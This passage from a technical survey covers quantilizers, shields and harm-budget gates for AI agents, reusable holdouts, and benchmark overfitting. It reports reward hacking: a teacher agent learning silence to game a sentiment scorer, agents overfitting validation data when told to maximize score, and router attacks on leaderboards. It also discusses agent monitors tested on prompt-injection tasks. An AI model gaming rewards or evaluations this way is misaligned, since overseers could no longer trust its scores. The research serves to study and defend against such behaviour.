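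Instead of multiplying ratios along a history, Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, compares how often the agent and the base policy visit each state of the world. Let Z_Q(s) and Z_B(s) be the shares of time they spend in state s. Later steps count for less in these shares, since step n (counting from zero) has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ for some λ below 1. Harm is an unknown penalty on states that is never negative. If D is the max divergence between the two sets of shares,

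D = max ln(Z_Q(s)/Z_B(s)),

the agent's average penalty is at most e^D times the base policy's, as in the guarantee for a single decision. The *quantilal* policy is the one that maximizes

average score − η e^D,

where η sets the price of worst-case harm.

This measure need not grow with the number of steps. Suppose the state records only whether the last reply was a refund, and the clerk is in the refund state 10% of the time. An agent that always sends refunds is always in that state, so its ratio is still 10 after a million replies, whereas the ratio for the whole history would be 10^1,000,000.

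Kosoy shows that a computer can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The unknowns are the shares of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. These shares must add up to 1, fit the environment's transition probabilities, and be zero in any state that the base policy never visits. The program then maximizes a number V that, for every state s, satisfies

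V ≤ average score − η Z_Q(s)/Z_B(s).

All these conditions are linear in the unknown shares, so standard linear programming methods can solve the problem. Dividing the share for each action by the total for its state gives the probability with which the agent should take that action.

Unlike the composition theorem for decisions, this calculation requires the environment's transition probabilities. Someone who doesn't know how customers react to refunds can't calculate how much time an agent will spend with angry or dishonest customers.

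The cap also covers only harm that the state description records. If the state shows only the last reply, a penalty can't depend on five refunds in a row. The designers could extend the state to cover the last five replies, but the clerk sends five refunds in a row only one time in 100,000, so the ratio for an agent that always sends refunds rises from ten to 100,000. Adding memory therefore brings back the exponential factor, with the length of the memory as the exponent.

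The cap can also fail to prevent irreversible harm if the time horizon is too long. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of causing a catastrophe that lasts forever. If λ is 0.999, the run effectively lasts about 1,000 steps, and the base policy spends about a millionth of its weighted time in the catastrophic state, so the cap works well. If λ is so close to 1 that the run effectively lasts a trillion steps, the base policy spends 99.9% of its weighted time there, and an agent that caused the catastrophe at once would have a ratio of only about 1.001. The time horizon therefore has to be much shorter than the average time the base policy takes to cause a catastrophe.

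### Quantilizing over states with false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also treats harm as a property of states, but its base distribution is a uniform choice among all states, with no trusted human policy. This is safe under the assumption that few states have false rewards.

In the simple version, the agent explores until it has seen every state. It then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let c be the share of corrupt states, and suppose at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have a reward of δ or more. In the worst case, every corrupt state is in the top group and is really worth nothing. The agent then lands on a corrupt state with probability at most c/(1 − δ), and its average shortfall from a perfect reward is at most

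1 − δ(1 − c/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c, which is about 0.97 in the earlier example, where 0.1% of states are corrupt. At most 3.2% of the top group can then be corrupt, so the shortfall of 0.06 comes in equal parts from the lower threshold and the chance of landing on a corrupt state.

The researchers tested this in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. Over 100 runs of a million steps, ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01 with four goal tiles. The quantilizing agent with δ = 0.8 averaged 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from a random choice among the five high-reward tiles. With only one goal tile, it averaged 0.05, or 0.38 with the best threshold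 tested.

Runs vary widely around the averages because a run that settles on the corrupt tile earns nothing from then on. The guarantee limits how often this happens but doesn't limit how bad it is when it does.

In most tasks an agent can't collect rewards by staying in one place, so the paper also defines a general version that chooses among policies. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies would fail if many of them got their reward from the same corrupt state. The general agent therefore picks policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states, and favours those that get reward from more states. The researchers consider this version impractical because of the data and computation it needs. Its guarantee also weakens when the agent has to spend much of its time travelling between rewards.

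### Dividing a risk allowance among steps

If designers can estimate the probability of harm, they can budget it directly instead of limiting how far the agent departs from a base policy. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) do this for reinforcement learning with *shielding*, in which a monitor overrides unsafe actions.

RECREG trains a task policy to earn rewards and a backup policy to avoid safety violations. Before each action, it estimates the probability of ever violating the safety rule if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup. If this probability is below the step's allowance εₜ, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup chooses the action. The allowances for all steps must sum to at most ε, the total risk the operators accept.

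Allowances add because any violation that occurs after the task policy has acted can be assigned to the step of the task policy's last action before it. Everything after that action came from the backup, and the check at that step had kept the chance of such a failure below εₜ. Summed over all possible steps, these chances are at most the sum of the allowances. A run can also fail before the task policy has acted, with a probability no greater than the backup's own risk from the start.

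Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem bounds the total risk at ε if the backup's starting risk is below ε and the allowances add up to at most ε. These conditions are slightly too weak. Suppose ε is 1%, and the allowances are 0.01% for the first step and 0.99% for the second. Every possible first action has a 0.9% chance of a violation. The task policy then proposes a shortcut with a 0.98% risk, when the backup's action would have had none. The shield permits the shortcut, and the total risk is about 1.9%. Operators can avoid this by subtracting the backup's starting risk from ε before dividing up the rest.

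Dividing the allowance equally among steps is usually too cautious, since most steps don't use their share. For runs with no fixed end, the researchers suggest making each step's share inversely proportional to the square of its number, so the first step gets 61% of the total and the tenth only 0.6%. In practice they keep a running balance and subtract only the risk of an immediate violation at each step, because subtracting the whole future risk every time would count the same danger repeatedly.

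RECREG can calculate the risks exactly if the environment is known, or learn them from experience. The next table compares the exact version with ProbShield, another shield for known environments, on four small simulated tasks.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
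| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more on every task. Each method fell just short of the required safety on one task, a shortfall that Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to sampling error.

Learning the risks takes a great deal of experience. If violations show up within H steps and the estimates may be off by e, the theorem for the learned version requires the agent to try every action in every state a number of times that grows with (H/e)². That factor is a million for H = 10 and e = 0.01, and at least 10^14 for an allowance of one in a million per step.

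### A small rate per step and a large risk per episode

Other systems budget the share of actions that are harmful. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) protects people who let an AI agent operate their phone. One model scores the risk of each proposed tap or typed entry, and the system runs the action only if the score is below a threshold. For rejected actions, a second model can request the user's confirmation, prompt the agent to reconsider, or abort. The researchers set the threshold from labelled examples so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of autonomous actions are harmful.

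A 1% limit on each action's risk of harm can allow a much higher risk over a whole task. If a task took 50 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about 40%.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove in *G-CARB* that the harm rate per step may be almost no guide to the risk of harm over a whole episode. Suppose every episode has 20 actions, and in half of the episodes the last action leaks private data. Each episode's harm rate is at most 1/20, so a limit of 5% per action allows them all, even though half of them leak data. If the episodes were longer, the rate would be lower, but half of them would still end in a leak.

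Their own system budgets harm per episode. It keeps a *harm ledger*, which records whether any of several listed harms has happened so far. The ledger can detect harm that no single action reveals, such as when an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to an outsider. A recorded harm stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage.

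Before each action, a simple scorer rates the danger, and a gate stops the agent if the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers replay n recorded episodes and count how many would have ended with harm in the ledger. They choose the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of harmful episodes)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the accepted risk per episode. If new episodes come from the same source as the recorded ones, the probability of harm in the next episode is then at most α, averaged over possible sets of recordings.

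Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which text that the agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. They recorded 984 episodes for each of two 14-billion-parameter language models. They then split the episodes at random 200 times, each time using half to set the threshold and half to test it. Without a gate, 13.3% of one model's episodes and 22.5% of the other's ended in a recorded harm.

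A gate that budgeted the rate per step, a simplified version of the approach in CORA, met its 5% target for the first model with a rate of 2.7%. But 13.3% of episodes still ended in harm, the same share as with no gate. With a 5% budget per episode, G-CARB reduced this share to 3.5%, but it had to interrupt about half of the episodes, and the share of tasks completed without a handoff fell from about 44% to about 17%. For the second model, G-CARB stopped almost every episode under the same budget.

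G-CARB also traces which earlier records a proposed action depends on and passes only those to the scorer. On AgentDojo, the same number of randomly chosen records worked about as well. The tracing helped in artificial tests where harmless episodes closely resembled leaks. There, G-CARB stopped every leak and no harmless episodes, while a gate given the full history stopped a third of the harmless ones.

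Yu and colleagues prove that a gate that can't distinguish harmful episodes from harmless ones must block at least 1 − α/p of the harmless ones, where p is the share of episodes that are harmful. If p = 20% and α = 5%, the gate must block at least 75% of harmless episodes.

The ledger also limits the guarantee to harms that someone has listed and a program can recognise. It may miss a paraphrased leak, and nobody has independently checked its entries against human judgment. Very small budgets need very large records, because with n recorded episodes the formula can't give a result below 1/(n + 1), even if none of them was harmful. A limit of one in a million would need at least 999,999 episodes.

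### When the base policy can take over safely

An optimization budget covers harms that nobody listed and doesn't need an estimate of risk at each step, but it needs a trusted base policy and allows much less optimization. RECREG's backup policy suggests a way to combine the two approaches, which the following derivation makes precise.

Suppose that after any history the agent can reach without a catastrophe, the base policy could take over with a risk of at most r for the rest of the run. Compare two plans. In one, the agent makes t decisions and the base policy makes the rest. In the other, the agent makes one more decision before handing over. By the guarantee for a single quantilized decision, the extra decision multiplies the remaining risk by at most 1/q, so it adds at most (1/q − 1)r. After k decisions, the total risk is at most

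r(1 + k(1/q − 1)).

This bound grows linearly with k, even though the harm may depend on the whole history. With r = 10^−9 and q = 0.1, an agent could make 1,000 decisions with a total risk of about nine in a million, while the product bound would be useless after nine decisions.

The condition is demanding because it must hold in situations that the base policy would almost never reach by itself, and its records contain little information about them. The condition fails for the ten fraud checks. The clerk's chance of revealing all ten is one in 1,024 at the start, but it doubles with each check that the agent explains, and after nine it is one in two. A monitor that recalculated this risk before each reply could enforce a limit of 1%. It would let the agent explain three checks and then hand over to the clerk, who would reveal the other seven with a probability of 0.8%. But this would work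 only if someone had already recognised that the ten explanations were dangerous together.

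## Differential privacy as protection for a measure that is reused

An optimization budget limits how far an agent departs from its base policy. Statisticians have already used the composition theorems differently, to protect the data behind a proxy. In their work, privacy loss measures how much a choice depends on any single data point. Developers who compare many versions of a system on the same test data can track this loss across comparisons to keep the scores accurate.

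### How repeated selection overfits a test set

Suppose the retailer keeps 1,000 old complaints as a test set, and an expert has marked which of two possible replies to each one is right. Developers write 1,000 versions of the complaints software that all pick replies at random, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. Each version's test score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and the best of the 1,000 will score about 55% by luck.

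The developers can get a much more misleading score by reversing the answers of every version that scored below 50% and letting all 1,000 versions vote on each complaint. After the reversals, every version agrees with the expert slightly more often than chance on the test complaints, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The combined version gets about 79% of the test complaints right but still only 50% of new ones.

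This is *overfitting*, and it is worst in *adaptive* data analysis, where earlier answers determine later questions. In the example, only the final vote depends on earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example, in which an analyst checks the sign of d unrelated variables and then adds them up. The false effect grows with √(d/n), where n is the number of data points, whereas picking the best of d worthless candidates produces an error that grows only with √((ln d)/n).

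### Why a private choice can overfit only slightly

Suppose a procedure looks at a test set S and chooses a version of the software, and the choice is ε-differentially private. Two test sets count as neighbours here if they differ in one complaint. Write φ_S(x) for the score, between 0 and 1, of the chosen version on complaint x. Now take one complaint x out of S, put a new one from the same population in its place, and call the result S′. Privacy makes each choice at most e^ε times as likely on S as on S′, so

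E[φ_S(x)] ≤ e^ε E[φ_S′(x)].

A procedure that looks at S′ never sees x. To the version it chooses, x is just another new complaint, so the mean on the right is that version's expected true score. Averaging over all the complaints in S gives

expected test score ≤ e^ε × expected true score.

If every version is worthless and ε = 0.05, the chosen version's expected test score is at most 52.6%. The inequality has the same form as the quantilizer's cost guarantee.

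Experts already knew this result about averages, and Dwork and colleagues proved a *transfer theorem* showing that a large error is also unlikely in any single analysis. In one version, a private procedure outputs a question whose answer is an average of values between 0 and 1. If ε is at most √(τ² − ln 2/(2n)), where n is the number of data points in the sample, the sample average differs from the population average by more than τ with probability at most 3√2 e^(−τ²n). For an error of at most five percentage points with 99% confidence, 2,420 data points and an ε of 0.048 are enough. A single question fixed in advance would need about 1,060 data points.

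The theorem holds however the analyst chooses her questions, as long as she sees the data only through private answers. Post-processing preserves privacy, so her next question is also a private output. The proof also extends beyond averages. Suppose that, for each possible conclusion, the probability of drawing a dataset that makes it misleading is at most β. If ε is at most √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), the probability that the actual dataset makes the analyst's conclusion misleading is at most 3√β.

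### How many questions a dataset can support

Adding noise makes each answer less accurate but allows the same data to support more answers. One data point changes an average by at most 1/n, so an answer with privacy loss ε₀ needs noise of about 1/(nε₀). The transfer theorem requires a total privacy loss of roughly τ. Under basic composition, each of m answers can have a loss of τ/m, and the noise stays below τ only if n is at least about m/τ². Under advanced composition, each answer can have a loss of about τ/√m, so n only needs to be about √m/τ², ignoring logarithms.

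The table shows how the required number of data points grows with m when the accuracy is fixed.

| Questions and answers | Data points needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact averages | log m |
| Adaptive, exact averages | m |
| Adaptive, noise, basic composition | m |
| Adaptive, noise, advanced composition | √m, times logarithmic factors |
| Adaptive in only r rounds | r log m |
| Adaptive, with a very slow algorithm | log m, times the logarithm of the number of possible data points |

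With basic composition, adding noise is no better than collecting a new sample for every question. Advanced composition provides the whole improvement from m to √m, so n data points can support about n² questions instead of n. The second row follows from Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack. After about n exact answers, an analyst can ask one more question whose answer is true of the sample but false of the population.

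The 2014 proof for advanced composition needed a δ of about 10^−232 for an error of five points with 99% confidence. Bassily and colleagues soon improved the dependence on δ exponentially.

Under a standard hardness assumption, no algorithm that runs in reasonable time can answer many more than about n² questions accurately from n data points. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved a limit of about n³, and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered it to about n². If each data point has far more attributes than there are data points, a nearly optimal limit holds even with unlimited computing power. These limits apply to the worst case, in which the analyst knows the true population and chooses questions to make the answers fail.

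### The reusable holdout

Analysts usually train a model on one part of their data and test it on a separate *holdout set*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets analysts use the same holdout set many times.

For each question, Thresholdout calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus some noise, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise and subtracts one from a budget B. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

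This applies the sparse vector technique, in which only answers above a threshold use up the budget. An analyst whose results hold up on the holdout set can therefore keep asking questions almost indefinitely. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than n².

To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence for 1,000 questions, of which ten may overfit, the theorem's formulas require a holdout set of about 17 million data points. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires, and drew it from a normal distribution instead of a Laplace distribution.

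Their main experiment used pure noise. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 data points with 10,000 variables, and a coin toss decided each point's label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. Her classifier predicted the label by a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated of these. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

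The size of this error follows from the set-up. About 5% of the worthless variables, or roughly 500 out of 10,000, pass the test by chance. Each has a correlation of about 0.015 with the labels in the holdout set. But 500 such variables voting together predict those labels correctly about 63.3% of the time, which matches the experiment.

When the analyst could check the correlations only through Thresholdout, the classifier essentially did not overfit the holdout set. In another experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly but genuinely correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The best possible accuracy in that experiment works out to about 61%, which is lower than the accuracy measured on the ordinary holdout set when the data were pure noise.

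### How much overfitting happens in practice

Machine learning researchers routinely reuse test sets, usually without privacy noise. Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, calculates live scores from one part of a hidden test set and the final ranking from another, as *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing results from the two parts often revealed significant overfitting. But a 2019 meta-analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026).

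Other researchers collected new test images for two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models' accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

Fregonara and her or his colleagues' own experiment measured the effect directly.

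In one experiment, researchers trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 models with random settings, then picked the best one by its score on either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Picking on the test set raised the test score significantly on every benchmark. But on both image benchmarks the same model won either way in at least 40% of runs, and the average gain was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The experiment covers only one choice among 30 random candidates, so it does not rule out larger errors after a long adaptive search.

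Bertran and colleagues studied longer searches, in which AI agents developed models for eight tasks over up to several hundred rounds per task, with only the validation score as feedback. Scores on the validation data and on unseen holdout data stayed close throughout. The agents did equally well when told only whether a model had beaten the previous best.

Such limited feedback gives a guarantee without added noise because it allows few possible histories. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement. A validation set of 5,000 examples is large enough to measure, to within 4.7 percentage points and with 95% confidence, all the models these histories could lead to.

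The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. A new agent given only the training data and a short description of the method could not reproduce these gains.

Leaderboards that publish several scores per model are easier to exploit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of "routers", which send each question to one of two models by a random rule. A final router followed the majority of the rules that had scored well, as in the vote among worthless versions of the complaints software. One form of leaderboard revealed only new records in the total score, while the other revealed a router's score on each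 task if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. In the table, the score gap is the 90th percentile of the largest difference between scores on the reused and held-out data, and a false winner ranks first only on the reused data.

| Benchmark | Score gap, total only | Score gap, task scores | False winners, total only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
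| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

Allouah and Duchi also prove that, for k submissions, the necessary size of the test set grows only with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k if the number of criteria grows with log k. Their attacks show that a weakness exists, but not how often it affects ordinary development.

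Commercial developers have a reason to search harder for a high score than ordinary researchers do. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high by luck alone.

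Such luck matters more on small test sets. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent systems each solved half of such tasks on average, the best would solve about 69 of the 100. Real submissions resemble each other, so the actual effect is probably much smaller.

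### A measure that is wrong on average

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that training on data from Chatbot Arena can more than double a model's score on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions. If the model has learned what Arena users like, a new sample of their votes will also show the gain, even if the model is no better at anything else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of a similar bias toward formats and subjects that are popular on the site. The transfer theorem does not cover this kind of systematic error in the proxy.

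A reward model trained on biased labels shows the difference. The figures here are invented, but the conclusion follows from the theorem. Suppose careful readers would prefer a long reply to a concise one in 40% of cases, but hurried labellers choose the long one in 60%. A reward model trained on the hurried labels will favour long replies. With 1,000 test labels, the measured preference for long replies is 60%, give or take 3 percentage points. With 100,000, the margin falls to 0.3 points, but the measured preference is still 20 points too high.

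Privacy noise does not change this. With 100,000 labels and ε = 0.05, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points. The transfer theorem implies that the measured 60% is close to the figure the same labellers would give for new replies, but the developers wanted the figure careful readers would give.

Differential privacy preserves a bias that most labellers share, because it is designed to let a procedure learn facts about the population. A study of smoking should reach the same conclusion with or without any one participant's data, and a reward model should likewise learn the same preference with or without any one labeller's. Privacy does limit the influence of a few bad labels. With ε = 0.05, replacing ten labels makes any choice at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. Replacing 1,000 raises that bound to e^50, which is too large to be useful.

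One of the eight tasks in Bertran and colleagues' experiments was to train a reward model on human preferences. The validation and holdout scores agreed, but both came from the same collection of labels, so their agreement is not evidence that the labels were unbiased. Gao and colleagues avoided the question of label bias in their overoptimization experiments by treating the gold model's labels as correct.

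Privacy accounting also does not stop a system from choosing an extreme policy. If customers give high ratings to refunds in almost every recorded complaint, a private procedure will choose to refund every complaint, because no single record determines the choice. An optimization budget limits that choice because its guarantee also bounds the loss from systematic errors.

The two guarantees can be combined. The difference between a policy's measured score and its true value has two parts:

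measured score − true value = (measured score − average proxy score) + (average proxy score − true value).

If the developers choose the policy with a differentially private algorithm, the transfer theorem guarantees that the first part is below τ with high probability. If no action is more than 1/q times as likely under the chosen policy as under the base policy, the second part is at most c/q, where c is the proxy's average overestimate under the base policy, counting underestimates as zero. With τ = 0.05, c = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the measured score is, with high probability, at most 0.15 too high. More test data can reduce only the 0.05. To reduce the other 0.10, the developers need a larger q or a proxy that overestimates less under the base policy.

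## Trusted baselines, resets and parallel copies

An optimization budget limits how many times more likely an agent can make a harm than its base policy would. Operators can turn this into a limit on the harm's probability only if they know how often the base policy causes it. They also have to count every departure from the base policy against a single budget, even if training continues for months or the agent runs in a thousand copies.

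### How many trials a baseline needs

If each run of the base policy independently has probability p of a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in N runs is (1 − p)^N. Cloete and colleagues therefore state that after N clean runs, the failure rate is at most p with confidence 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 95% confidence, this upper limit is about 3/N, so 300 clean runs support a limit of 1%, and a limit of one in a billion requires three billion clean runs. If one of the N runs ends in catastrophe, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.

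The table shows what budget a clean record supports if the operators accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe per run.

| Clean runs | Limit on the baseline risk | Largest budget | Decisions at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1.2 nats | 0 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 5.8 nats | 2 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 10.4 nats | 4 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 13.8 nats | 6 |

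Ten times as much evidence adds 2.3 nats, enough for one more decision at q = 0.1. Each run must also be long enough for the harm to develop. If a run consists of ten complaints and a clerk spends five minutes on each, three billion runs would take about 1.5 million years of full-time work.

Operators can sometimes calculate the probability of a rare event instead of counting how often it happens. A clerk who refunds one complaint in ten, independently each time, will refund ten in a row with probability 10^−10, and a few thousand complaints are enough to estimate the one-in-ten rate. But this calculation depends heavily on the refunds being independent. If the clerk is too tired to check anything in one of every 10,000 runs of ten complaints, and refunds them all, the true probability is a million times higher. The overall refund rate would hardly change, so the records might not reveal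 the mistake.

### When the base policy is a learned imitation

A clerk can't report the probability of every possible reply, so the base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to such a model may not keep an agent close to the people the model imitates.

One reason is that an imitator is trained to minimize KL(people‖imitator), which penalizes it heavily for ruling out things people do but only lightly for allowing things they never do. If people never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, the divergence is only 0.01 nats. A 0.1-quantilizer based on this imitator could take the action 10% of the time. Its log ratio to the imitator would be 2.3 nats, but its log ratio to the people would be infinite.

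The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe people's behaviour, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts people well has a longer counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs and then maximizes the agent's reward. If E has never happened, both programs fit the record equally well, so the longer one keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one, where Δ is the number of extra bits.

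An agent can wait for E and then act as the longer program predicts. This adds at most about Δ bits of divergence, or 0.69Δ nats, however long the agent continues. More training data helps only if it makes simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Their theorem concerns KL divergence, but their proof implies that a cap on max divergence has the same weakness. The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximizing policy gives it, so no log ratio exceeds Δ bits.

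The theorem doesn't show that a very small budget is unsafe. A budget of 13.8 nats is about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text, and a program that recognises an event and then searches for the best plan would normally be longer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system is an ideal imitator of this kind. They ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, to see whether a real system is similarly easy to divert.

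An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral as the student, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Plain Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent's KL divergence from it over the whole conversation was capped at 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicts more of them.

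The agents with 10 nats did the same thing less reliably. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and rated plain Mixtral's above the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time. Making the conversation longer without raising the budget did not make silence rarer, so total divergence mattered more than divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e^10) has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The experiment was small and the harm was trivial. There were three agents at each budget after the researchers discarded one that had learned poorly.

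Operators can respond by testing the imitator instead of the people. The composition theorem holds for any base policy, so if the imitator completes N clean runs without any optimization, 3/N is an upper bound on its own risk. The bound also covers new events, as long as they occur as often in the trials as they will later. This takes just as many runs as before, and the bound no longer applies if the world changes after the trials.

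Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. If three plausible models put the chance that a clerk sends a voucher at 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. With high probability, the set contains the true model of the people, in which case the imitator never overestimates how likely they are to take an action. Any cap on divergence from the imitator, whether max divergence or KL, then also holds for divergence from the people. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small set of neural networks as a substitute where a catastrophe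 is possible.

### Refilling a privacy budget

Privacy systems need a rule for what happens when a budget runs out. *Boost* (Kostopoulou, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2023) describes two commercial examples. Chorus, Uber's system for querying its customer data, stops answering new queries. LinkedIn's Audience Insights resets the budget and continues, which the paper describes as sacrificing privacy.

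A reset doesn't undo earlier losses. If a system allows a loss of ε = 1 each day and resets the count every morning, the cap on a year's loss is 365 by simple addition. Advanced composition with δ = 10^−6 lowers it only to about 269. Neither cap offers real protection, since even a loss of 20 allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of nearly 500 million.

A new budget is reasonable when it covers new data. Kostopoulou and colleagues divide a database into time periods and keep a separate account for each, so a query about this week uses none of last week's budget. By parallel composition, a record that belongs to only one week incurs only that week's privacy loss. But the protected unit is one record, and a person may have many. Someone who hires a bicycle every week appears in 52 weekly accounts after a year. If each account had a budget of 10, the total Kostopoulou and colleagues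 use in their experiments, the cap on that person's privacy loss would be 520.

Boost saves budget by storing old answers and reusing them. On Covid-19 and bicycle-hire data, it made a budget last 1.7 to 15.9 times as long as the best simpler design did. An agent can't save budget this way, because repeating an old action affects the world again, whereas copying an old answer reveals nothing new about the data. If software draws "refund" once from a 0.1-quantilizer and then repeats it nine times without further optimization, it still produces ten refunds, so the accountant has to deduct all 23 nats.

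Refilling an optimization budget is just as dangerous. With a new budget of ln 1000 every day, the factor in the cost guarantee is 1,000 after one day, a million after two and a billion after three. By the third day, a harm with a base probability of one in a billion could be certain.

Daily budgets are safe if harm on one day doesn't depend on what the agent did on others. They can also be safe if, each morning, the base policy could take over with a known small risk r for the rest of the run. By the earlier argument for single decisions, each day then adds at most (e^D − 1)r to the total risk. With r = 10^−9 and D = ln 1000, the agent could work for about 1,000 days before this bound reached one in a thousand. The operators would need separate evidence that r still holds in the situations the agent had created, because the start of a new day doesn't show that it does.

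### Moving the reference model

Some developers refill the budget by replacing the reference model they measure change against. *Scaling Up RL*, a 2025 report from NVIDIA, describes using this method to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and other tasks with answers that a program can check. As the model moved away from its reference model, the KL penalty grew until it dominated training and progress slowed. The researchers then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, which set the penalty back to zero. They did this several times over eight training runs, usually when scores on validation tasks fell or stopped rising.

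With these resets and several other changes, the average score rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Checkable answers are a better proxy than a learned reward model, but the proxy still had gaps. During the third run, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, so the researchers added a penalty for this.

It is possible to calculate how far resets can take a model. Let Qᵢ be the reference in round i and R(y) the reward for reply y. If the developers maximize mean reward minus β times the KL divergence from Qᵢ, the best policy is the exponential weighting described earlier:

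Qᵢ₊₁(y) ∝ Qᵢ(y) e^(R(y)/β).

If each round reaches this optimum and its policy becomes the next reference, then after n rounds

Qₙ(y) ∝ B(y) e^(nR(y)/β),

where B is the original model. This is the policy that a single round would produce with a penalty of β/n. As n grows, the penalty relative to the original model disappears and the policy approaches pure maximization of the proxy.

Developers who measure divergence only from the latest reference after each reset may miss a large shift away from the original model. Suppose one kind of reply has a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a billion under the original model, and every other reply has a reward of zero. With β = 0.434, each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded reply by ten, so after nine rounds the model gives it half the time. The KL divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.56 nats and totals only 0.69 over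 the nine rounds, but the divergence from the original model is 9.7 nats.

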